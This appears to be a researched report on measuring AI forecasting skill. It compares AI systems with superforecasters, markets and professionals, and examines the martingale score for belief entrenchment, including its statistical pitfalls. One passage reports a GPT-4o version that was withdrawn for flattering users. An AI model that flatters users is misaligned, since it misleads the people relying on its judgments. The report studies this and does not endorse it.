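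Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that a peer score measures how much better a forecaster did on a question than everyone else who answered it. The scores on each question add up to zero, so a hard question does not lower everyone's score. The same peer score indicates less skill against weak forecasters than against strong ones. To compare two forecasters, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score, which is 100 times the natural logarithm of the first forecaster's probability for what happened divided by the second's. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.66), or −9.5.

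ForecastBench's human experts and newest AI systems have no questions in common, so to compare them it subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. This is fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that the average entry does better relative to the market when the price is near 50%. Correcting for this changed the human experts' score by only 0.0006, so it hardly affects the comparison between people and AI.

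### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the chances in the worked example really are 30% and 70%, so that A is exactly right and B is slightly overconfident. The side that both favour wins 70% of the time. When it wins, A's Brier score is 0.09 and B's is 0.04, so B does better by 0.05. When it loses, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.64, so B does worse by 0.15. On average, B is worse by

0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01.

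The two possible differences are 0.20 apart, and their standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. This standard deviation is about nine times the gap the tester wants to detect.

Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.092/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The number of questions is therefore

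n = (2.80 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 660.

With the worked example's 100 questions, the test would detect that A is better only about one time in five. Without pairing, so that A and B answered separate sets of questions, each would need about 8,600 questions.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but many are not. If they come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, the required number of questions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With five questions per group and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8 and the tester needs about 1,190 questions. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by first averaging the Brier score within each event, so each event counts as a single score. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight.

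Forecast errors can be correlated across a whole subject. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that some experts consider this one large correlated error. If they are right, a hundred questions about AI progress may provide little more information than a few.

Small gaps between leading models therefore mean little on most benchmarks. In FABench, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.4 and Kimi K3 scored 57.2 with full access to search. These convert to Brier scores of 0.173 and 0.183, the same gap as between A and B. If the two models' scores differ from question to question as much as A's and B's do, 287 questions are less than half the number needed to tell the models apart.

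### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. In 2025, superforecasters were still clearly ahead. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave their Brier score as 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) soon reported a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but only in a backtest on ForecastBench questions.

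The live results changed in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above them on market questions. A test comparing its accuracy with theirs gave a p-value of 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. P-values this high mean only that the tests found no clear difference, and the institute describes the results as parity, not as a win for AI.

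The human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who, according to Dominus, made them once, in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have settled. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. The company has a commercial interest, but the objection is sound. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters beat the market price by 0.0173 and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220. The difference is less than 0.005, while the 95% interval for the superforecasters alone runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354. The data are consistent with parity, but also with a clear lead for either side. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

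ForecastBench also shows forecasters a market price, which is ten days old when the forecasts are due. Its own test models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without this price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly harsh because that price is more accurate than the older one forecasters saw. However, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying the older price. This does not undermine the comparison with superforecasters, who saw the price too, but it makes a good score on market questions weak evidence that a system could forecast well without a market to consult.

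Early results can be misleading. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that only one still did in April, after more questions had settled. Published index scores can also change when the forecasts stay the same, because the institute rescales all scores by the average difficulty of a growing pool of questions. This rescaling lowered the superforecasters' score from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026.

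Metaculus runs a fairer contest in one respect, since people and bots answer the same new questions. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot could not qualify through luck on these. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* explains that the statistical test for the first contest in the series, held in 2024, amounts to a paired t-test on log scores.

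The bot team's head-to-head score against the professionals was −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 a year earlier. The geometric mean of the probabilities the bots gave to what happened was about 18% lower than the professionals' in 2025 and about 1% lower in 2026. The remaining gap is not statistically significant. Judging by the width of the interval, Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

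Later results favour AI more. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck affects who wins a single tournament, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. But three AIs in the top five are unlikely to be a fluke, and the result matches the trend on ForecastBench and in Metaculus's team contests. On questions that settle within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

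The ForecastBench ranking and both Metaculus contests measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether AI systems caught up by separating likely events from unlikely ones or by correcting overconfidence.

### AI against the markets, and how calibrated it is

Prophet Arena and FABench report calibration separately. Prophet Arena is a live test that adds 20 events a day from Kalshi, a prediction market. Yang and colleagues tested 23 models on events that settled before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport. They highlight five of the models.

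| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

GPT-5 is about as accurate as the market. The other four models have worse Brier scores than the market despite being better calibrated, so the market's advantage over them must come mostly from better resolution. Betting on the models' forecasts would have lost money, and GPT-5's would have returned 94 cents on the dollar. The models also saw the market prices, so their accuracy comes partly from those prices, as on ForecastBench.

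OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated of the 23 models, outperformed the others mainly on its most confident forecasts. When it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%, it was almost always right. Such forecasts are common, so getting them wrong too often worsens both a model's Brier score and its calibration error.

FABench tests newer models and blocks prediction-market sites, so its agents cannot look up the price. Fifty-four of its questions correspond to Polymarket contracts. Without search, all the models did worse than the market on these questions, by 1.8 to 10.8 points on the Brier Index. With search, six of the eight came within 3 points of the market, and the best three were slightly ahead. That is impressive for agents that had to find the evidence themselves, but 54 questions are too few to show that any of them beats the market. Some of the prices are also weak benchmarks. Half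 of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket had attracted no more than about $10,000 in trades, and most of the other 21 had a slightly different settling rule from the corresponding contract.

Search improved every model's accuracy over all 287 questions, by 3.4 points on average. The benefit may depend on how much searching the tester allows. In an earlier version that allowed at most 20 tool calls per question, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored lower with search than without it on 232 questions dated to March.

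Searching also has a limit that more tool calls won't remove. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a forecast of 50%, with or without search. Wang and colleagues read the agents' research on some of these questions to find out why. In one case, all the published box-office forecasts for a film were too high, so searching kept returning the same mistaken consensus. In another, an agent applied one coin's production timetable to a different coin.

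GPT-6 Astra's expected calibration error was 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.110, although their accuracy was within a point of each other. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread 287 forecasts evenly over FABench's ten bins would average an error of about 0.06 from random variation alone. GPT-6 Astra's figure is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, while Claude Opus 5.5's probably reflects some. Search reduced the calibration error of seven models but raised that of the weakest, Qwen3.6-35B, from 0.125 to 0.139, even though its accuracy improved.

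### What outcomes cannot reach

All these tests concern the near future. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months and FABench at most six. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that few public records exist of scored forecasts more than a year ahead, even for people. A backtest can't easily fill this gap, because a model forecasting 2026 as if from 2001 would need to have no information about the years between, and today's models are trained on text from all of them. One alternative to waiting for outcomes is to check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another.

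Some questions about the near future never settle either. For example, we can check whether unemployment will rise if a government cuts spending only if the government makes the cuts. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago. To study cause and effect, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which an experimenter can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. The results apply to economic policy only if skill at forecasting in the game carries over. Value questions can't be scored this way because they have no outcome to observe, even in a game.

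Outcomes are also a poor guide to the reasoning behind a single forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one. The forecasters may have reasoned badly, or 5% may have been a good estimate and this was the one time in twenty that such an event happens.

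Even over many questions, an outcome score doesn't measure how the forecaster arrived at its probabilities. In the worked example, A and D score the same, although D reached its final estimates only by correcting overconfident first ones.

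## The martingale score for belief updates

To see how D reached its final estimates, a tester has to also look at its first estimates. The martingale score, M, tests whether the first estimates predict the later changes.

### Why the expected change is zero

Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 60% chance of launching a product this year, and a trade journal will report on the company's factory tomorrow. The forecaster thinks the report has a 75% chance of being encouraging if the launch is going ahead, and a 12.5% chance if it is not.

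In 100 cases like this, the forecaster would expect 60 launches, 45 of them after an encouraging report, and 40 failures, 5 of them after an encouraging report. A launch would therefore follow 45 of the 50 encouraging reports, so an encouraging report should raise the forecaster's belief to 0.9. A launch would follow 15 of the 50 discouraging reports, so a discouraging one should lower it to 0.3. The two kinds of report are equally likely, and the average of the later beliefs is

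0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6,

which is the belief the forecaster already has.

The same is true for any numbers. By the law of total probability, for any claim H and any piece of evidence E,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

The left side is the present belief. The right side is the average of the beliefs a rational forecaster would hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. The expected change in belief is therefore zero. A quantity with this property is a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

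The property limits only the average change, so most changes can go in the same direction. For example, a forecaster at 0.6 may have a 90% chance of rising to 0.65 and a 10% chance of falling to 0.15. The average is 0.6, although the forecaster can be fairly sure that its belief will go up. A test that only counted rises and falls would wrongly treat this as irrational.

In most of the experiments described below, the models receive no new evidence and only think. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing by thinking, since it would already have drawn every conclusion. But a reasoner with limited time can learn from thinking as it would from new evidence, so the martingale property is still a reasonable standard.

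### From the property to a score

A single change in belief can't reveal the average change, so a test needs many. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property to test how language models learn from data in their prompts. The models violated the property on simulated data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a test in which a model repeatedly answers the same ordinary multiple-choice question. The probabilities drifted over the early answers, which also violates the property.

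He and colleagues, who presented their score at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, instead pool the changes of belief on many different questions and fit a straight line:

change = β1 × first estimate + β0 + error.

M is the estimate of β1 by ordinary least squares, the method that makes the squared errors as small as possible. If bᵢ is the first estimate on question i, dᵢ is the change, and b̄ and d̄ are their averages, then

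M = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σ(bᵢ − b̄)².

If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the numerator is zero on average, and M differs from zero only by chance. A t-test checks whether M is further from zero than chance would explain. The test compares actual changes with zero, so it assumes that the forecaster's expectations about the evidence were right on average.

The five forecasters in the worked example have the following scores.

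| Forecaster | Lower first estimate and change | Higher first estimate and change | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, no change | 0.7, no change | 0 |
| B | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, +0.1 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.1, no change | 0.9, no change | 0 |
| D | 0.1, +0.2 | 0.9, −0.2 | −0.5 |
| E | 0.5, no change | 0.5, no change | undefined |

B's first estimates are 0.2 from their average, and each moves 0.1 further away, so M is (0.1 × 0.2) / 0.2², or +0.5. D's first estimates are 0.4 from their average, and each moves halfway back. E gives the same first estimate every time, so the denominator is zero and M is undefined.

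A and C have the same M, although only A is calibrated. The M scores of B and D are equally far from zero, although only D's estimates improved.

The slope also doesn't measure any shift that is the same for all questions. If a forecaster raised every estimate by 0.1, its changes would be perfectly predictable, but M would be zero and the shift would appear only in β0. And a positive M does not always mean that beliefs moved further towards the side they already favoured. If estimates of 0.6 and 0.9 fall to 0.4 and 0.8, M is +0.33, even though both moved away from the favoured side. Reading a positive M as belief entrenchment is safe only if the fitted line predicts zero change at an initial estimate near 50%. He and colleagues list only the slopes in their main results, so readers can't check this for each model.

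He and colleagues also considered predicting only the direction of each change, but rejected this because it ignored the size of the changes and gave results that looked random. The example of the forecaster at 0.6 who will probably rise to 0.65 is another reason to reject it.

### The experiment on six models

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

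The questions came from three domains. The forecasting questions were from Metaculus and Polymarket, and the value questions were opinions from r/ChangeMyView. In the third domain, the model acted as an area chair at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and judged whether to accept a paper after reading its abstract, the reviews and the authors' replies.

The models reasoned either by chain of thought, where a model works through the question step by step, or by self-debate, where two copies of the model argue for opposite answers.

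He and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a question. Some runs had none. A "critical thinking" prompt told the model to consider that it might be wrong and be careful about reinforcing its existing beliefs. A "prior-conforming" prompt told it to argue only for its existing belief and never hint at the opposite view. This last prompt was partly a check on the method, because a good measure of entrenchment should rise when a model is told to entrench. The design has 108 combinations of model, prompt, reasoning method and domain, and the study cost about $1,500 in model fees.

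The judge model, usually GPT-4o, estimated the probability at each reasoning step. He and colleagues are too confident in concluding that bias in the judge is very unlikely to explain their results. They rely on the judge's estimates correlating well with those of human evaluators and other models, but these correlations compare levels of belief, while M depends on changes. Two judges can agree about which claims look likely and still disagree about whether a step raised or lowered the probability. When another model did the reasoning, the first change also partly reflects disagreement between that model and GPT-4o, because the first estimate is largely GPT-4o's own view.

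Experimenters may not need the judge with newer models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney disease screening and the party game Werewolf. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a rating, a bet or a decision. For the best models, predicting another answer from the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the improvement over chance achieved by using all the remaining answers together. For weak models, the stated probability predicted the other answers much less well.

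Smolin and Wilder also measure a model's belief partway through a chain of reasoning. They stop the model, ask several separate copies for a probability, and compare the answers with those that follow other chains about the same case. In the two models they tested this way, about half of the variation in the answers came from which chain the model had followed. They did not test the martingale property, but their method could supply the beliefs for such a test without a judge.

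### What the scores were

The scores in the experiment are slopes for a single reasoning step, whereas B's +0.5 covers all the reasoning between its first and final estimates. Small slopes compound over several steps. If B had taken six steps with the same slope each time, that slope would have been about 0.07, because 1.07⁶ is about 1.5.

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, and 48 of those were significantly above zero. He et al. report mean scores of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. If the fitted line crosses zero at a belief of 0.50, a slope of 0.037 moves a belief of 0.60 to about 0.62 over six steps, and a slope of 0.103 moves it to about 0.68.

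The mean of 0.086 for paper review uses the absolute values of the scores. Three of the scores were negative, and the mean with signs included is 0.057. All three came from the prior-conforming prompt, and two were significantly below zero.

The table gives the average published scores for the six models.

| Domain | Chain of thought, no prompt | Chain of thought, critical thinking | Chain of thought, prior-conforming | Self-debate, all prompts |
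|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 | 0.143 |

In forecasting, the prompts had roughly the intended effect. The prior-conforming prompt doubled the average score, and the critical-thinking prompt lowered it, though only in three of the six models. On r/ChangeMyView the prompts made little difference.

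The check failed in paper review, where telling models to entrench lowered the average score to about zero. One possible reason is that one-sided reasoning led some models to the same verdict on most papers. If estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 both fall to 0.1, the higher one falls further, and M is −1. A model can therefore be extremely stubborn and still have a negative M if its judge's first estimates vary.

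Scores for r/ChangeMyView were higher than forecasting scores in all 18 chain-of-thought comparisons with the same model and prompt, so chance is an unlikely explanation. He et al. find the higher scores worrying because nobody can check answers to value questions against outcomes.

Under self-debate, none of the 18 forecasting scores was significant, and 12 were negative. The lack of significance alone is weak evidence against entrenchment, because the debate scores are much less precise than the chain-of-thought scores. For example, a debate score of 0.094 on r/ChangeMyView was not significant, while a chain-of-thought score of 0.012 in forecasting was. But since most of the forecasting debate scores were negative, they show no sign of entrenchment.

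He and colleagues conclude from a regression on all the data that debate reduces entrenchment. Their scores support this for forecasting and, less clearly, for value questions. But in paper review, debate had the higher score in 13 of 18 comparisons, and 11 of its 18 scores were significantly positive. Debate's average score in paper review, 0.143, is the highest in the table. Even this comparison is rough, because the steps in a debate may differ in length from those in a chain of thought.

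DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.051 on r/ChangeMyView with chain of thought, against 0.112 for the other five models. It was also the only one of the six trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Nearly all leading models now have such training, so their scores may be lower too, but one model is not enough to show this. He and colleagues say they did not study this kind of reasoning systematically.

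They also ran a small test on the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 because it flattered users. Its chain-of-thought score on r/ChangeMyView was 0.070, while the version in the main experiment scored 0.067. The prompts differed, so the comparison is loose, but M did not clearly separate the version known for flattery from the other one. This is unsurprising, since flattery is a tendency to agree with the user, and M measures only how a model's beliefs change from its own starting point.

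### Whether M predicts accuracy

He and colleagues argue that M can stand in for accuracy on questions without outcomes. To support this, they regress the Brier score on the absolute value of M in the two domains where they could compute a Brier score. Each data point is one setup, meaning a model with one prompt and one reasoning method, tested on more than 100 questions from one domain. Six models, three prompts and two methods give 36 setups per domain.

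In forecasting, setups with a larger absolute M had worse Brier scores. He et al. report that this association remained in versions of the regression that controlled for domain, reasoning method, model and prompt.

The differences in accuracy were small. For chain of thought on forecasting questions, the fitted Brier score is slightly better than 0.25 when M is zero and slightly worse when M is 0.04. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the regression mostly compares forecasters that were barely better or worse than that. Today's best systems forecast far more accurately, so the relation may not hold for them.

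He et al. use the absolute value of M because a negative M violates the martingale property as much as a positive one does. This suits a measure of irrational updating, but it means the regression doesn't test whether entrenchment in particular goes with bad forecasts. For example, B and D both have an absolute M of 0.5, but only B is entrenched.

This also affects the real data. The largest absolute score in forecasting, 0.093, came from DeepSeek V3 under self-debate with no prompt. The score was negative and not significant, so it was probably largely random error, but it counts in the regression as the worst violation in the domain. The 18 chain-of-thought setups are better evidence because all their forecasting scores were positive, so taking the absolute value doesn't change them.

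Eighteen or even 36 data points is a small sample, and the points are not independent, because the same models and kinds of question recur. The result also applies only to whole setups, so it doesn't show that an answer is more likely to be wrong if the model moved further towards its first view on that question.

In their discussion of future work, He and colleagues write that they have demonstrated a causal link between entrenchment and accuracy in forecasting. A regression on observed scores can't establish this, because some other weakness could produce both predictable updates and bad forecasts. The prompts are closer to an experiment. In forecasting with chain of thought, the prior-conforming prompt raised M in five of the six models, and reasoning under it did not bring estimates closer to the outcomes. But the prompt bans mentioning the opposite view, which changes much more than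 M, so it is hard to say which change kept the reasoning from improving the estimates.

Under the other prompts, reasoning tended to move estimates slightly towards the outcomes. Reasoning can therefore help overall even when M is positive, but a positive M suggests that it helped less than it could have.

The paper contradicts itself about whether entrenchment corresponds to lower accuracy in paper review. In the results section, He and colleagues write that it does, as it does in forecasting, and in the abstract they claim that M predicts accuracy in domains with known outcomes. In the limitations section, they write that the study does not demonstrate the correlation for paper review, and they suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as outcomes. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* nevertheless repeats the claim that the correlation holds in both domains.

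The statement in the limitations section is more credible because it is more specific and goes against the authors' interest. Noisy decisions would make a real correlation harder to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that M is useless in paper review. But without one, forecasting is the only domain with evidence that M predicts accuracy.

That is a weak basis for using M to stand in for accuracy on value questions, where it would be most useful. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* gives another reason for caution. It compared a range of system prompts, averaging over about ten models, and found no correlation between a prompt's accuracy in forecasting and its accuracy in paper review. If accuracy doesn't carry over between these two domains, a sign of accuracy in one may not indicate accuracy in the other. He and colleagues suggest testing M in open-ended domains by looking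 for other consequences of entrenchment, which wouldn't require outcomes.

### Newer models and new evidence

Repeating the experiment on current models would take little work. TruthSeekingGym already combines the martingale test with chain of thought and self-debate, but *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* gives no results.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied M to five newer models with reasoning switched on: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. They used a very different task, in which each model had to find the best option in a large set, such as the best combination of chemicals and temperature for a reaction. The model chose a batch of experiments, saw the results, and chose again, for ten rounds. The results came from existing datasets, not new experiments.

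After each round, GPT-5-mini used the model's reasoning to estimate the probability that the model assigned to each ingredient being in the best recipe. M is the slope from a regression of the change in these probabilities on their previous values. Akke and colleagues corrected M for noise in the measured beliefs, because this noise would otherwise push it below zero even for a rational forecaster.

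The corrected M was still negative at every step. Ingredients that a model rated highly tended to lose probability after the next results, and those it rated low tended to gain. Akke and colleagues interpret this as overreaction, in which the models gave a few new results more weight, and their earlier estimates less, than a rational forecaster would. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds.

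A second test, from the economists Augenblick and Rabin, gave the same result. It compares the squared movement of beliefs with the fall in uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no claim with probability p can be measured by p(1 − p). The martingale property implies that the two are equal in expectation. In the product launch example, uncertainty is 0.24 before the trade report. Afterwards it is 0.09 if the report is encouraging and 0.21 if it is not, an average of 0.15, so the expected fall is 0.09. The belief moves by 0.3 in either case, and 0.3² is also 0.09. All five models overreacted, meaning that their squared belief movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty.

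The judge probably did not cause this result, since Akke and colleagues found the same overreaction when they inferred beliefs without it, from the experiments that the models chose.

This doesn't refute the finding of entrenchment in the older models, because He and colleagues gave their models no new information between estimates, while Akke and colleagues supplied new data in every round. A model may entrench when it has only its own arguments to go on and overreact when new results arrive, which is roughly the explanation Akke and colleagues propose.

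They also varied how much the models already knew about a task. One version gave the real names of the chemicals, another replaced them with generic labels, and a third disguised the task as a choice among unrelated things such as cars and trees. The models overreacted in all three, so a lack of background knowledge doesn't explain the negative scores. The arrival of new data may explain them, but the two studies also differ in their models, their judges and the kind of belief they measured.

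A direct comparison would give one set of models the same forecasting questions twice, once with time to think and once with news arriving between the estimates. He and colleagues suggest adding a search for evidence to their method, and note that the main difficulty is keeping the search from revealing the outcome.

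## What noise and miscalibration do to tests of belief updates

M is the covariance between first estimates and the changes to them, divided by the variance of the first estimates. If the martingale property holds, M is zero apart from chance, as He et al. prove in an appendix. The converse is false, because M can be zero even when every change is predictable.

One example is the forecaster that raises every estimate by 0.1. Another adds 0.05 to first estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 and subtracts 0.05 from first estimates of 0.5. If the three first estimates are equally common, the rises at 0.2 and 0.8 tilt the line equally in opposite directions, so M is zero. If half of the first estimates are 0.5 and a quarter are at each of the other values, the average change is also zero, so the pattern can't be detected from the intercept either.

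A tester can catch the second forecaster by averaging the changes separately for low, middle and high first estimates, though this takes more questions. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) state the general principle in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a draft of an article published in 2021. Under the martingale property, the change multiplied by any function of the forecaster's earlier beliefs must average zero. Each function gives a different test, and each test misses some violations.

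C's M is also zero, but C satisfies the property because it never changes its beliefs. The property rules out predictable changes but doesn't require a forecaster to respond to evidence, so no test based on it can detect a forecaster that ignores everything it reads.

### Good corrections to bad first estimates

The martingale property concerns the change a forecaster expects given its own beliefs, while a tester observes the actual changes. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) separates these by using one set of probabilities for the forecaster and another for the world. If the two sets differ, a forecaster can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still change its beliefs in a predictable direction.

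Take the forecaster in the product launch example, who starts at 0.6 and moves to 0.9 after an encouraging report or 0.3 after a discouraging one. Now suppose that such launches really happen only 40% of the time. Encouraging reports then arrive with probability 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.375, and the average later belief is

0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.3 = 0.525.

Although the forecaster interpreted both reports correctly, the belief falls by 0.075 on average because the evidence corrects a first estimate that was too high.

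D is in the same position. Its M of −0.5 comes entirely from its overconfident first estimates, which good evidence corrected, although the value looks like a serious fault.

The same problem can make a good forecaster look entrenched. If a forecaster starts at 0.4 and 0.6 and moves to the correct 0.3 and 0.7, its M is +1, twice B's. It moved further towards the side it already favoured because its first estimates were too cautious. This probably doesn't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found in forecasting, since correcting excess caution would have left their models clearly more accurate than a forecast of 50%, which they were not. We can't check accuracy in this way for value questions.

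### The link to calibration

M becomes a measure of calibration if the outcome replaces the final estimate. The change is then y − b, where b is the first estimate and y is the outcome, and

M = Cov(y − b, b) / Var(b) = Cov(y, b) / Var(b) − 1.

The fraction on the right is the calibration slope, which is the slope from regressing outcomes on forecasts. A calibrated forecaster has a slope of 1, so its M is 0. C's forecasts are 0.8 apart, but the frequencies of the events are only 0.4 apart, so its slope is 0.5 and its M is −0.5. Here, a negative M indicates overconfidence and a positive M underconfidence.

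The outcome y minus the first estimate equals the update (the final estimate minus the first) plus the remaining error (y minus the final estimate). Regressing this total on the first estimate therefore gives a slope equal to the ordinary M plus the slope from regressing the remaining error on the first estimate.

| Forecaster | First to final estimate (M) | Final estimate to outcome | First estimate to outcome |
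|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The last column gives the correction that each forecaster's first estimates needed. D made the −0.5 correction it needed. C needed the same correction but made none. B needed no correction but made one, which its final estimates would have to undo. When outcomes are known, a tester should therefore compare M with the calibration slope minus 1, not with zero. Without outcomes, a tester can't use M to distinguish D's improvement from a calibrated forecaster's overreaction.

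A calibration slope of 1 does not prove calibration, just as an M of zero does not prove rational updating, because errors at different forecasts can cancel. The statistician David Cox proposed a similar regression in 1958, using log-odds, in which perfect forecasts have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Lai and colleagues object that perfection is an unrealistic standard, since any real forecaster will fail the test if it answers enough questions. The same is true of M, so its size matters more than its statistical significance.

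In *Prequential probability* (1999), Dawid and Vovk describe a betting game that tests the forecasts themselves. A gambler starts with £1, never goes into debt, and may place any bet that is fair according to the forecaster's current probabilities. If the forecasts are good, the gambler should not be able to get rich. A higher peak balance indicates a worse fit between forecasts and outcomes, and its inverse is comparable to a p-value, so £20 corresponds to 0.05. The tester needs to know only the forecasts and the outcomes, not how the forecaster arrived at its probabilities. A gambler could profit against D by betting on events that D first put at 10%, but not by betting against its final estimates.

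### Noise in the measured beliefs

Miscalibrated first estimates can push M in either direction. Independent measurement errors push it down unless it is already −1 or lower. Suppose A's belief never changes, but each reading of it contains a random error. The tester will usually record a fall if the first reading is too high by chance, and a rise if it is too low.

A's true estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 have a variance of 0.04. Let the errors have a variance of 0.01, which means a typical error of 0.1. The first error raises the first reading and lowers the measured change by the same amount, so the covariance between the two is −0.01. The variance of the first readings is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. A's measured score is therefore

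M = −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.2,

although A never changed its mind. More generally, if V is the variance of the true first estimates and N is the variance of the errors,

measured M = (V × true M − N) / (V + N).

With these errors, B's score falls from +0.5 to +0.2, and a forecaster with a true score of +0.25 appears perfectly rational. The effect is smaller when beliefs are widely spread. C's true estimates have a variance of 0.16, so its measured score is only −0.06. E's true estimates have no variance, so its score changes from undefined to −1.

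Independent noise can't have produced the positive scores that He and colleagues report. The true scores may be higher, but probably not by much. The probabilities from GPT-4o, the usual judge, correlated at 0.78 with those from DeepSeek V3. If all of this disagreement were new random error at each reading, the average score of 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView would correspond to a true slope of about 0.41 per step, so noise would have lowered M by about 0.3. At that slope, a belief of 0.6 would reach certainty within five steps. More likely, most of the disagreement is stable from one step to the next and largely cancels out of the changes.

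Repeated sampling can correct for random noise. If the tester averages four independent readings of each belief, N falls to 0.0025 and A's score rises from −0.2 to −0.06. Two independent readings of the first estimate are enough to remove the bias, at least in a large sample. The tester uses one reading to calculate the change and the other to predict it, then divides the covariance between the change and the predicting reading by the covariance between the two readings. The errors are independent, so on average they add nothing to either covariance.

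Taking more samples doesn't remove errors that all the readings share. A judge model might give more extreme probabilities because it has read a longer argument for one side. Its later readings would then all be too extreme, and M would be positive even if the reasoning model's belief had not changed. Human evaluators or a second judge could reveal this error only if they don't make it too. Repeated sampling also doesn't correct miscalibrated first estimates.

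Removing random variation may also not always be right. Augenblick and Rabin point out that if a person's beliefs really fluctuate at random, it may be right to conclude that the person is not rational. The same question applies to a language model that gives 60% in one run and 75% in the next. Someone studying the model's average tendency would want to average out the variation, but all of it affects a user who asks once and acts on the answer.

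### The movement test

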